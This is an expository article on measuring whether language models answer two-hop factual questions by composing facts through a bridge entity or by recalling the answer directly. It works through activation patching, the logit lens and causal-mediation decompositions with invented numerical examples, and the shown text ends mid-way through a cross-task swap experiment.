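# Bridge-entity substitution as a measure of composed and directly recalled answers in language models

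## Two-hop questions, two routes to the answer, and the basic experiment

A two-hop question is one whose answer follows from two linked facts. The standard example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model can often complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without mentioning Texas. It may have worked out Texas internally and then the capital of Texas, or it may have gone straight from Dallas to Austin, two names that often appear together in text. The output is the same either way, so to find out which happened, researchers have to look inside the model and usually have to interfere with it.

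The notation comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, who treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Two linked facts then form a chain:

e1 –r1→ e2 –r2→ e3

Here e1 is Dallas, r1 is "state", e2 is Texas, r2 is "capital" and e3 is Austin. The middle entity, e2, is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The question describes it ("the state containing Dallas") without naming it. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so r1(e1) = e2 and the answer is r2(r1(e1)). They use only facts with a single correct or clearly best-known object, so every question has one right answer. The matching one-hop prompt, "the capital of Texas is", has the same answer but needs only the second fact.

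### Two routes to one answer

The compositional route reaches the answer through a representation of the bridge entity. The direct route, which many researchers call a shortcut, reaches the answer from the question's words without using the bridge entity.

There are good reasons to expect both routes. Models learn the separate facts, and they can sometimes combine facts that no training text has combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rules out a memorised link between e1 and e3. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. This is strong evidence that a compositional route exists, but little evidence of how much a model relies on it for Dallas, where a shortcut is available.

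A model can learn the direct route because text about Texas often mentions Dallas and Austin together, and training on next-word prediction rewards picking up such regularities. The direct route doesn't have to be a memorised sentence. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied tasks such as going from a film to its director's birth year, and asked whether one fixed shift could carry the model's vector for the input word to its vector for the answer. The better such a shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate entity in Llama 3 3B (r² = 0.65 across tasks). On the film task, they found no readable sign of the director, although the model got the birth years right.

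A model can also use both routes on the same question. Yang and colleagues expect predictions to combine several pathways, from shallow word co-occurrence to real multi-step inference. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both routes on the Dallas prompt.

A model that knows both facts can still get the composed question wrong. The compositionality gap, a term from Ofir Press and colleagues, is the fraction of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single hops correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tested and 39% in the largest. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains written for the study. The models knew nearly all the single hops but solved only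 11 or 12 of the composed questions in their first phrasing. A typical error was to stop at the bridge and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Shaky knowledge may account for part of any such gap. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer to a single-hop question does not prove that the model can reproduce the fact inside a longer chain. The gap also does not show which route produced the correct answers, because it only counts failures.

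### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer.

In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information within each position. In these models, attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "Dallas" can include information from "the capital of the state containing" but not from anything later. The last token of the description is therefore a natural place to look for Texas, since it is the first position where the hidden state can include information from the whole phrase.

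A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds an update to it, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)),

where h(l) is the hidden state entering layer l and F is whatever that layer contributes. The hidden states at one position thus form a running sum, the residual stream, to which every layer adds and from which every later layer reads. Several computations can write to the same stream, which is how two routes can push towards the same answer in one pass.

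After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix. This yields a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it measures how much more probable one answer is than the other, regardless of how probable the other tokens are.

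The logit lens applies that last step early. It rescales a hidden state from a middle layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and treats the result as a distribution over words, as though the remaining layers added nothing. If "Texas" ranks high at the "Dallas" position in some middle layer, the bridge entity is decodable from that hidden state.

The logit lens takes little compute but is rather crude. Belrose and colleagues found that in two model families, BLOOM and OPT, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, does better. Another option is to have the model describe the hidden state in words. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) insert a hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and see what the model writes.

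### One patching run, step by step

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run, then lets the model continue. The altered run is the recipient, and the run that supplies the activation is the donor. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including interchange intervention and causal tracing. Patching gives the experimenter more control than zeroing an activation, because the experimenter chooses what differs between the two prompts and keeps everything else fixed.

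For the Dallas question a run goes like this:

1. The experimenter runs the model on the donor prompt, "the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and saves the hidden state at "Oakland" after a chosen layer.
2. The experimenter runs the model on the recipient prompt, the one about Dallas, and records the logits without changing anything.
3. The experimenter runs the recipient prompt again, but at the chosen layer overwrites the hidden state at "Dallas" with the saved one. All later layers compute from the altered state.
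4. The experimenter compares the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" with and without the overwrite.

Sacramento is the counterfactual answer, the one that the second relation gives once California has taken the place of Texas. The quantity to watch is the logit difference, here LD = logit(Sacramento) − logit(Austin). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a common scale:

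effect = (LD patched − LD recipient) / (LD donor − LD recipient)

A value of 0 means the overwrite changed nothing, and 1 means the patched run favours Sacramento as much as the donor run does. For example, if LD were −7 in the recipient run, +7 in the donor run and +3 after the patch (invented numbers), the effect would be 10/14, or about 0.71. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the plain probability of the answer partly because it also detects components that work against the answer, which probability can miss.

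Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts, such as anything that distinguishes Oakland from Dallas or California from Texas. Both prompts ask for a capital, so patching doesn't reveal which part of the model makes the answer a capital.

### Decoding, use and amount

The logit lens may show Texas in the middle layers and Austin at the output, but this doesn't establish that the model used Texas to reach Austin. A hidden state can hold information that no later layer uses, or that arrives too late to affect the answer.

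*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) compares where the bridge entity can be decoded with where patching changes the final answer. On familiar data the two agree: the bridge can be decoded by about layer 5, and patching those same layers affects the answer. On unfamiliar facts, an ordinary transformer seems to retrieve the first-hop fact too late for the second hop to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies with a similar finding, that models often retrieve the correct bridge entity but then fail to use it in the higher layers.

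The order in which entities become readable also doesn't establish whether a model composed its answer or recalled it directly. If the model takes the hops in sequence, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final entity was readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity was at the subject. This counts against a simple sequence of hops but does not refute composition, since the bridge may have been present earlier in a form that the decoding method could not read.

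*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. It applied the logit lens to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. The lens ranked the fact's object among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts at the position where the object is stated, but for at most 0.1% at the bridge position across layers 8 to 26. A null result from the lens is therefore weak evidence for the direct route, and the film-director result above calls for some caution. Khandelwal and Pavlick say that logit-lens signals do not guarantee causal use, and they support their readings with interventions.

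If patching a hidden state changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the output depended on something in that state. The change in answer alone doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the bridge entity, as the invented numbers above illustrate. Austin led Sacramento by 7 points before the patch. Suppose the two routes add up, with 5 of those points coming through Texas and 2 directly from Dallas. A clean swap of Texas for California reverses the 5 and leaves the 2 unchanged, so Sacramento now leads by 3. The answer flips even though the direct route still favours Austin, and the effect of 0.71 matches the compositional route's share of the original lead, 5/7.

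But the saved hidden state came from the word "Oakland", so it may have carried information about Oakland as well as California. If it carried enough to cancel the direct route's preference for Austin, the same +3 would mean that the compositional route contributed only 3 of the original 7 points, or 43% instead of 71%. The two routes' contributions may also not simply add together in real models, which is one reason for the formal distinction between direct and indirect effects.

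Counting successes over many questions does not show how much each route contributes to the output. Yang and colleagues deliberately look for the compositional pathway even where it does not mostly determine the output, so a positive result in their test shows only that the pathway is active. It therefore matters what fraction of the output each kind of experiment can attribute to each route.

Whether a model composes an answer or recalls it directly matters when facts change. Suppose a redrawn border put Dallas in Oklahoma, and engineers edited that one fact into a model. A composed answer should change to Oklahoma City, while a directly recalled one may well remain Austin. Yang and colleagues argue that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing a model to correct the underlying facts will never be enough.

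A stale answer does not prove direct recall, though. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* compares ways of editing facts into a model. With three of them, including ordinary fine-tuning, the edited models correctly answered 36–45% of the two-hop questions where the hidden state at the bridge resembled the new entity through most of the layers that the second hop reads, and only 14–24% of the rest. In some of those failures, the compositional route may be working as usual but still using Texas as the bridge entity.

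## What a route's share of an answer can mean

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the compositional route supplied 5 of Austin's 7 points, so its share was 71%. That calculation works only if the two routes' contributions add. If they don't, a researcher can get two different percentages from the same model, one by altering the Dallas run and one by altering the Oakland run, and neither is a mistake. Epidemiologists faced this problem long before language model researchers did, for instance when they asked how much of the heart benefit of quitting smoking comes from lower blood pressure and how much comes from other effects. Their definitions apply to language models almost unchanged.

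### Four kinds of effect

Let Y(q, b) be the model's output, measured as logit(Austin) − logit(Sacramento), when the question is q and the bridge representation stands for b. This is the earlier logit difference with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that Austin has the higher logit. In an unaltered run, the question determines the bridge b(q), which is Texas for Dallas and California for Oakland. Patching lets a researcher combine a question with the other question's bridge and measure, for example, Y(Dallas, California).

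Take one question, q0, as the reference and compare another, q1, with it. Four effects follow:

- Total effect = Y(q1, b(q1)) − Y(q0, b(q0)). The question changes and the bridge changes with it.
- Natural direct effect = Y(q1, b(q0)) − Y(q0, b(q0)). The question changes, but the bridge stays as it was in the reference run.
- Natural indirect effect = Y(q0, b(q1)) − Y(q0, b(q0)). The question stays, but the bridge takes the value that the other question would give it.
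- Controlled direct effect at b = Y(q1, b) − Y(q0, b). The question changes while the researcher fixes the bridge at some chosen b in both runs.

These ideas go back to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992). According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect", whose ratio to the total effect is the fraction of the total effect that bypasses the intermediate variable. The name "natural" comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001.

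Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The patient in his example takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin kept at the untreated level, and the untreated patient takes none. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if the patient is made to take aspirin with or without the drug, because the drug then works.

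Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not always give the indirect effect, as *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) notes. For example, replacing Dallas with Houston leaves the bridge at Texas, so the indirect effect is zero. Suppose the replacement lowers Austin's lead by 2 points in ordinary runs, but by 3 when the researcher fixes the bridge at California in both runs. Subtraction would then attribute an effect of 1 point to the bridge, even though the bridge did not change in the ordinary runs. The same error can arise if the researcher fixes the bridge at zero or at an average value, as in ablation.

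In medicine, natural effects are contentious because nobody can observe them in a single person. The patient would have to quit smoking yet keep the blood pressure of someone who had not quit. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, which tries both exposures on the same people, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. Richardson and Rotnitzky add that no randomised experiment could test the extra assumptions in Pearl's approach. Even a total effect cannot be observed in one person, because each person shows at most one of the possible outcomes. Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Statistics*.

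Language models don't have this problem, because a researcher can run the same sentence again under any intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which first applied these definitions to language models. They gave versions of GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In their worked example, replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. They then measured how much of such changes passed through particular neurons and attention heads.

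We can therefore obtain all four values of Y(q, b) for the Dallas question if the patch changes only the bridge. We have already seen reason to doubt that it does when the patch uses the hidden state saved at "Oakland", but the definitions cause problems even with a perfect patch.

### One model, two percentages

Suppose a model gives the following values of Y. The numbers are invented.

| | Bridge is Texas | Bridge is California |
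|---|---|---|
| Question about Dallas | 6 | −1 |
| Question about Oakland | 2 | −6 |

Changing the question from Oakland to Dallas raises Austin's lead from −6 to 6, a total effect of 12 points. In the Dallas run, replacing Texas with California lowers the lead from 6 to −1, a fall of 7 points, or 58% of the total. In the Oakland run, replacing California with Texas raises the lead from −6 to 2, a gain of 8 points, or 67%. The direct effect also depends on the bridge. Changing the question from Oakland to Dallas adds 4 points if the bridge is Texas and 5 if it is California.

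If the researcher takes both effects from the same reference run, they do not add up to 12. With Dallas as the reference they are 7 and 4 in size, one point short. With Oakland as the reference they are 8 and 5, one point over. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Dallas, California) − Y(Oakland, Texas) + Y(Oakland, California) = −1

Having Texas instead of California as the bridge adds one point less when the question itself already favours Austin, so the routes are mildly redundant.

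Pearl showed that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. The direct effect of changing Oakland to Dallas is 5 and the indirect effect of changing Dallas to Oakland is −7, so the total effect of changing Oakland to Dallas is 5 − (−7) = 12. The direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total in linear models, but they may not in a transformer.

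Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up for attention heads in GPT-2, which they called surprising. Their condition for exact addition is that changing the mediator has the same effect whichever input the model is reading, which here would mean 7 = 8. But the total effects in that experiment were small. GPT-2 small had a total effect of 0.25, compared with 112 on the sentences about professions. When effects are small, any interaction is likely to be small too, so the finding only weakly supports assuming additivity when a patch reverses an answer.

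### Dividing the interaction

One way to get shares that sum to 100% is to assign the interaction to one of the routes. Researchers in the social and health sciences usually assign it to the indirect route. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, measure the direct effect with the mediator at its reference value, then the indirect effect with the treatment already changed. With Oakland as the reference, this gives 5 points to the direct route and 7 to the compositional one. Assigning the interaction to the direct route instead gives 4 and 8.

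The term "natural indirect effect" can refer to different quantities. For the same model and the same reference run, it is 7 under Zhou and Wodtke's definition and 8 under Pearl's, which Vig and colleagues also use.

Each rule assigns any effect that depends on both changes to one route. That can be reasonable if the purpose is clear. The appropriate figure is 7 for measuring how much Austin's lead in the Dallas run depends on having Texas rather than California, and 8 for measuring how far Texas can move a question that otherwise favours Sacramento.

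A second option is to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a scheme by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that splits the total effect into a controlled direct effect at a chosen reference bridge, an indirect effect, and two interaction terms. The first interaction term arises because the question's usual bridge differs from the reference, and the second because changing the question changes the bridge.

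With Oakland as the reference question and California as the reference bridge, the four parts are 5, 8, 0 and −1. With Texas as the reference bridge, they are 4, 8, 1 and −1. Both sets sum to 12. Reporting all four parts leaves out less information than the other rules do, but the researcher still has to choose a reference, and because one part is negative, the parts can't be read as fractions of the total. For the first set, it is correct to say that the routes contribute 42% and 67%, with an interaction of −8%, but it is hard to turn those figures into a sentence about how the model answers.

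The third option is to use the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each contributor with its average effect over all the orders in which the contributors could be added. With two routes there are only two orders, so the compositional route gets (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 points, or 62.5%, and the direct route gets 37.5%. This treats neither question as the reference. It assumes that both orders deserve equal weight and that the routes should split the interaction evenly. No single run of the model produces the resulting number.

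The choice of rule matters little when the interaction is 1 point in 12, but it can matter a lot in other cases. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, describe what they call paradoxes of natural effects. In one example, each unit of smoking raises blood pressure by one unit, and heart disease is the product of smoking and blood pressure. The usual split makes the whole effect indirect when smoking goes from 0 to 1 unit, but direct when it goes from 1 to 0. Read literally, this means that smoking more harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, while smoking less helps it only in ways that don't involve blood pressure.

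The interaction between smoking and blood pressure helps explain the paradox. From the non-smoking baseline, neither smoking alone nor raised blood pressure alone has any effect in this example, so the entire effect is interaction. The usual split always assigns the interaction to the indirect route, but reversing the direction changes the baseline and the size of the other terms. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the invented Dallas model, where the usual split gives the compositional route a share of 58% going from Oakland to Dallas and 67% going back.

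Natural effects can also fail to add up along a sequence of changes. In a second example by Kawakami and Tian, going from −1 to 0 has an entirely direct effect and going from 0 to 1 has an entirely indirect effect, yet going from −1 to 1 in one step has an entirely indirect effect. So for two-hop questions, the shares measured between Dallas and Oakland and between Oakland and Chicago do not determine the share between Dallas and Chicago.

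Kawakami and Tian fix both failures by adding up many small steps, but this requires a treatment that varies continuously or at least has an order, and cities have no natural order. Kawakami and Tian's symmetrised measures work for any treatment and, like the Shapley average, give the same split in both directions. They still don't add up along a sequence, so any share applies only to a particular pair of questions.

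### Why the shares add up to 100%

Researchers often measure the indirect effect by patching and subtract it from the total to get the direct effect. In the Dallas example, the compositional route gets 7 points and the direct route gets 12 − 7 = 5. The shares, 58% and 42%, sum to 100% by definition, and would do so even if the patch were badly flawed. If stray information about Oakland made Austin's lead fall by 10 points instead of 7, the direct route would get 2 points and the shares would still sum to 100%.

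Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, discusses this error in a related problem, finding which step of an AI agent's work caused its decision. An earlier version reported, as a check, that the mediated effect matched the total effect minus the direct effect to within about 10⁻¹⁶. But the code computed the mediated effect by that same subtraction, so the check tested only the computer's arithmetic. Mahale replaced it with a check that could have failed, a comparison against effects worked out by hand for a system with a known structure.

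Measuring the direct effect separately does not always add information. Suppose the researcher calculates it by subtracting the ordinary Oakland run's value from that of the Dallas run with a California bridge, which gives −1 − (−6) = 5. The swap used the same altered Dallas run, so that run's value cancels when the two effects are added, and the sum is 12 whatever that value is. Only the fourth run, Oakland with a Texas bridge, adds the information needed to measure the interaction.

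The patch could affect the direct route even if the interaction were zero. If the inserted state always moved the same few points of direct effect along with the bridge, both swaps would overstate the compositional route by the same amount, and the four numbers would still be additive.

### The choice of output scale

So far Y has been a difference in logits. Measuring the output of the same four runs on another scale changes the compositional route's share, as the table below shows for four scales. The two-way probability, 1/(1 + e^(−Y)), is the probability of Austin if Austin and Sacramento were the only possible answers. The proportional change in odds, which Vig and colleagues used, is the new ratio of the two answers' probabilities divided by the old ratio, minus 1.

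| Output scale | Share from swapping in the Dallas run | Share from restoring Texas in the Oakland run |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 58% | 67% |
| Two-way probability | 73% | 88% |
| Proportional change in odds | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| Did the answer flip? | 100% | 100% |

Every row describes the same model. On the probability scale, the first few logit points on either side of zero make the most difference and later points make very little, because a model that is already 99% sure of Austin can't become much surer. In odds, each extra logit point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so a gain of 8 points is tiny next to a gain of 12. The last row shows only whether the preferred answer changed, which it did in both runs.

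Averaging the two orders doesn't remove this dependence. The Shapley share is 62.5% in logits and 81% in two-way probabilities.

The scale can also create interactions. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found an effect of 112.3 when they replaced all the neurons at the profession word together, but the effects of replacing neurons one at a time summed to only 4.0. They concluded that neurons amplify one another. An effect of 112.3 means that the odds rose by a factor of about 113, or about 4.7 logits. If thousands of neurons each contributed a small part of those 4.7 logits, with no interaction in logits, their separate effects on the odds scale would also sum to about 4.7. So the choice of scale may account for much of the apparent synergy. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many sentences. Vig and colleagues also report that their results were robust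 to other metrics.

A good argument for using logit differences in the two-hop case is that the residual stream is a running sum, so independent contributions come closer to adding up in logits than in probabilities. They still may not add exactly, because of the final rescaling and because later layers respond to what earlier ones wrote. Users may well care most about the last scale in the table, which treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of six points.

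### When either route would be enough

A harder case is one where both routes lead to Austin and either is enough on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives Austin a probability of 0.98 when both routes work, 0.95 when only one works (whichever it is) and 0.02 when neither does. Together, the routes raise the probability by 0.96. Removing either route while the other still works lowers the probability by only 0.03, or 3% of that rise. Adding either route to a model that has neither raises it by 0.93, or 97%. The two routes' shares therefore sum to about 6% when measured by removal, which leaves 94% of the rise unattributed, and to 194% when measured by addition.

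Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes and each would have been enough alone. On the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, shows the difficulty with the philosopher Ned Hall's example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers miss causes in the same way when they disable components one at a time. Self-repair in language models is a related case, in which the second cause acts only if the first fails.

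Mueller recommends looking for causes in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and by injecting it where it is not. In the invented example, the two tests would disagree sharply, which would reveal the overdetermination. The Shapley value would not reveal it, because it gives each route 50% here but would also do so if the two routes contributed equally and independently, or if the answer required both.

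It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so that removing any of them makes a visible difference. The shares also depend on the scale. In logits, each route's share is 12% by removal and 88% by addition, which is less extreme than 3% and 97%. But much of the redundancy in the example is real, because if the two routes had simply added up in logits, either one alone would have given Austin a probability of only 0.5.

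Removing a route tests whether it is necessary given everything else in the model, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient without the other route, but neither necessity nor sufficiency is a share of the answer. In the four-cell example, a Texas bridge is necessary for the model to prefer Austin in the Dallas run and sufficient for it to do so in the Oakland run. A researcher who ran only those two tests might conclude that the model only composes the answer, although the question itself contributes 4 or 5 of the 12 points. In the overdetermined example, each route is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the model needed both routes, each would be necessary and neither sufficient, and measuring by removal would assign the whole effect to each.

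Removing the Texas bridge only takes away its contribution, whereas replacing it with California also raises the score for Sacramento. In the overdetermined model, removing Texas barely changes the answer because the direct route is enough. If California replaced Texas, the direct route would still favor Austin but the compositional route would favor Sacramento, and Austin's lead might well disappear. A swap can therefore detect a compositional route that removal misses, but the size of the change depends on the strength of both bridges.

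Routes can also have opposite effects without any intervention. If the compositional route adds 9 points to Austin's lead and the direct route subtracts 3, the total is 6 and the compositional route's share is 150%. Mahale shows how such cases distort rankings based on the mediated share, and also examines a simple invented chain in which a retrieval step affects the outcome both directly and through a later tool call, with equal weight. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses what it received and the two influences cancel exactly, so the retrieval step's total effect is zero although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. When effects have opposite signs or the total is close to zero, it is better to report them in logits than as percentages.

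### From one question to many

Published results usually cover hundreds of questions, and a route's share can mean two different things. The share of effect is the fraction of a change in output that the route accounts for. The share of prompts is the fraction of questions on which a test detects the route at all.

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and the total effect is always 12 points, from −6 to 6. In the first model, the compositional route accounts for 60% of the effect on every question. In the second, it accounts for all of the effect on 60 questions and none of it on the other 40. The average share is 60% in both, but swapping the bridge flips the answer on 100% of questions in the first model and 60% in the second. Neither the average share nor the flip rate alone is enough to show whether a model blends the two routes on each question,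 as the first does, or switches between them from question to question, as the second does.

The flip count can also change abruptly. If the compositional route's share in the first model dropped from 60% to 45% on every question, a swap would leave Austin ahead by 0.6 points each time, and the score would fall from 100% to 0%. Any test with a threshold behaves this way. Mueller observes that interpretability researchers often begin with continuous effects and then apply an arbitrary cutoff to decide which components count as causes.

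The average share of effect across questions depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the compositional route contributes 9 of 12 points on one question and 0.5 of 2 points on another. The average of the two shares, 75% and 25%, is 50%. Adding up the points first gives 9.5 out of 14, or 68%. The first method gives every question equal weight, including those with small total effects, where the ratio is least stable. The second gives more weight to questions on which the model strongly distinguishes the two answers.

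Which number is more useful depends on the purpose. An engineer who has edited a model to put Dallas in Oklahoma cares mainly about the share of prompts on which the new bridge changes the answer. That figure is less useful to a researcher studying how the model arrives at Austin, because a direct route can supply a third of the lead on every question without showing up in it.

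## Replacing the whole hidden state that holds the bridge entity

The definitions above assume that a researcher can change the bridge entity alone, but the simplest swap overwrites the entire hidden state at one token position. The conclusions a researcher can draw from this swap depend on which prompt supplies the state, the position and layer at which it is inserted in the other prompt, and which answers count as effects of the swap.

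### The donor prompt

The Dallas experiment described earlier takes its hidden state from the prompt "the capital of the state containing Oakland is". The model reads "the capital of" before "Oakland", so the hidden state at "Oakland" may already contain the answer, Sacramento, as well as California. If the patched model answers "Sacramento", it may have composed the answer by applying the recipient's question to California, or it may have repeated an answer already computed in the donor run, and the output would be the same in both cases.

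The remedy is a donor that asks for something else, such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". Each combination of state and question now has its own answer:

| Answer after the patch | What it combines | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Texas, capital | The patch did not change the answer |
| Sacramento | California, capital | The counterfactual answer: the model applied its own question to the new state |
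| Los Angeles | California, largest city | The inserted vector carried the donor's answer, or its question |
| Houston | Texas, largest city | The donor's question moved but its bridge did not |
| Anything else | | The patch damaged the computation |

Hidden states can carry the donor's question. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples of two-step tasks, such as naming a country's capital in lower case, and averaged the hidden states at the final token. They then inserted that average into prompts that required only one of the steps and gave no examples. On a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as real examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 on average, using the best layer for each task. A state taken at "Oakland" may carry less of the question than one taken at the final token, but there is no reason to assume it carries none.

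Asking for the largest city keeps "Sacramento" out of the donor's answer but leaves Oakland in the vector, and a direct route could lead from Oakland to Sacramento. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* avoids both problems by using a donor prompt that contains no question and mentions no city. It takes the hidden state at the entity's name in a neutral sentence, which here would be "This is about California". In unedited models, inserting another entity's hidden state at the bridge position produced that entity's second-hop answer on 68% of 213 questions in Qwen2.5, 57% in Llama 3 and 58% in Qwen3.

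Those rates are higher than the 51%, 43% and 45% at which the same models composed their own facts on the original chains. So the success rate of a swap does not measure how often a model composes unaided, because a neutral donor supplies a clean representation of California that the model would normally have to work out from a description. The test shows that later layers can use the bridge entity if they receive it.

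### The position and the layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, provided much of the evidence on where models represent the bridge entity. They built 82,020 questions such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they dropped any question that the model could still answer with the song or the first relation missing. This removes the easiest shortcuts, so their results cover questions that the models were already more likely to answer by composing the two facts.

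Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at the last token of the description ("Imagine") in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly, usually in early layers. On questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at layer 9 of 32 on average, and the answer became readable at the final token ("is") at layer 16. Two checks tested whether information moved from the description to the final token: blocking attention between them and decoding what arrived. At least one check detected this movement in 71–96% of cases or slightly more, mostly in the middle layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* found no inversion of the order of hops across layers on two-hop questions, though its four-hop results are evidence against a simple sequence of hops.

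The last token of the description is therefore a sensible place for the swap, but the result depends largely on the choice of layer. Swapping the vectors for "Dallas" and "Oakland" before the first layer is equivalent to swapping the words, so the patched run is identical to an ordinary run on the question about Oakland. The effect is 1 even in a model with no compositional route. After the last layer the effect is 0, because the model computes its next word from the prompt's final token alone. In any model, then, the effect must go from 1 to 0 between these two points as information leaves the position. The effect at any single layer doesn't give the bridge's share, and picking the layer with the highest success rate favours early layers, where the swap comes close to rewriting the question.

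A different second relation doesn't help here, since the vector for "Oakland" before the first layer contains nothing about either relation. A neutral donor makes the result easier to interpret, but it too replaces whatever information about Dallas the direct route would have read from that position.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* shows that the range of layers where replacement works can be narrow. On a separate set of questions, inserting the correct bridge entity's state raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the entity. This worked in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, but failed in late layers. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, keeps reading from the bridge position until about layer 24. Cutting attention to that position only after that point left the answers intact. A swap at layer 20 could therefore replace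 a vector that the model is still using but fail to produce the new answer, because the new entity arrived too late.

### A swap between tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a swap in which the donor's second relation differs from the recipient's, as part of a study of 18 tasks. Nine chain facts (from a book to its author's birth year, for example), three translate a word's antonym, and the other six involve numbers, spelling or colours. The prompts contain ten worked examples and don't name the relations, because naming them might push the model towards composing.

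They sorted items by how clearly the logit lens shows the intermediate result, measured by the result's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it ranks first among all tokens, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. For the swap, an item has a compositional signature if the intermediate result reaches at least 0.5 in some layer, and a direct signature if it never exceeds 0.2. In Llama 3 3B, 82% of items score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most clearly have one signature or the other. Nearly every item that asks for an antonym in Spanish has a compositional signature. Items that ask the model to add 100 to a number and double it have a spread of scores.

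The strength of the signature only weakly predicts whether the model will be right. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22), a correlation that could easily arise by chance with so few tasks. In four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The intermediate result is also often readable when the model answers incorrectly.

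For the swap, Khandelwal and Pavlick paired tasks that share a first step. The recipient might ask for the Spanish antonym of "bogus" (authentic, then "auténtico") and the donor for the German antonym of "philosophical" (practical, then "praktisch"). They took the donor's hidden state from the place where the intermediate result was easiest to read. They always inserted it at layer 18 of Llama 3 3B, about 70% of the way through the query's tokens. The average changes on the antonym tasks were:

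| Answer | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | auténtico | −0.95 |
| Recipient's antonym in the donor's language | authentisch | −0.40 |
| Counterfactual answer | práctico | +0.20 |
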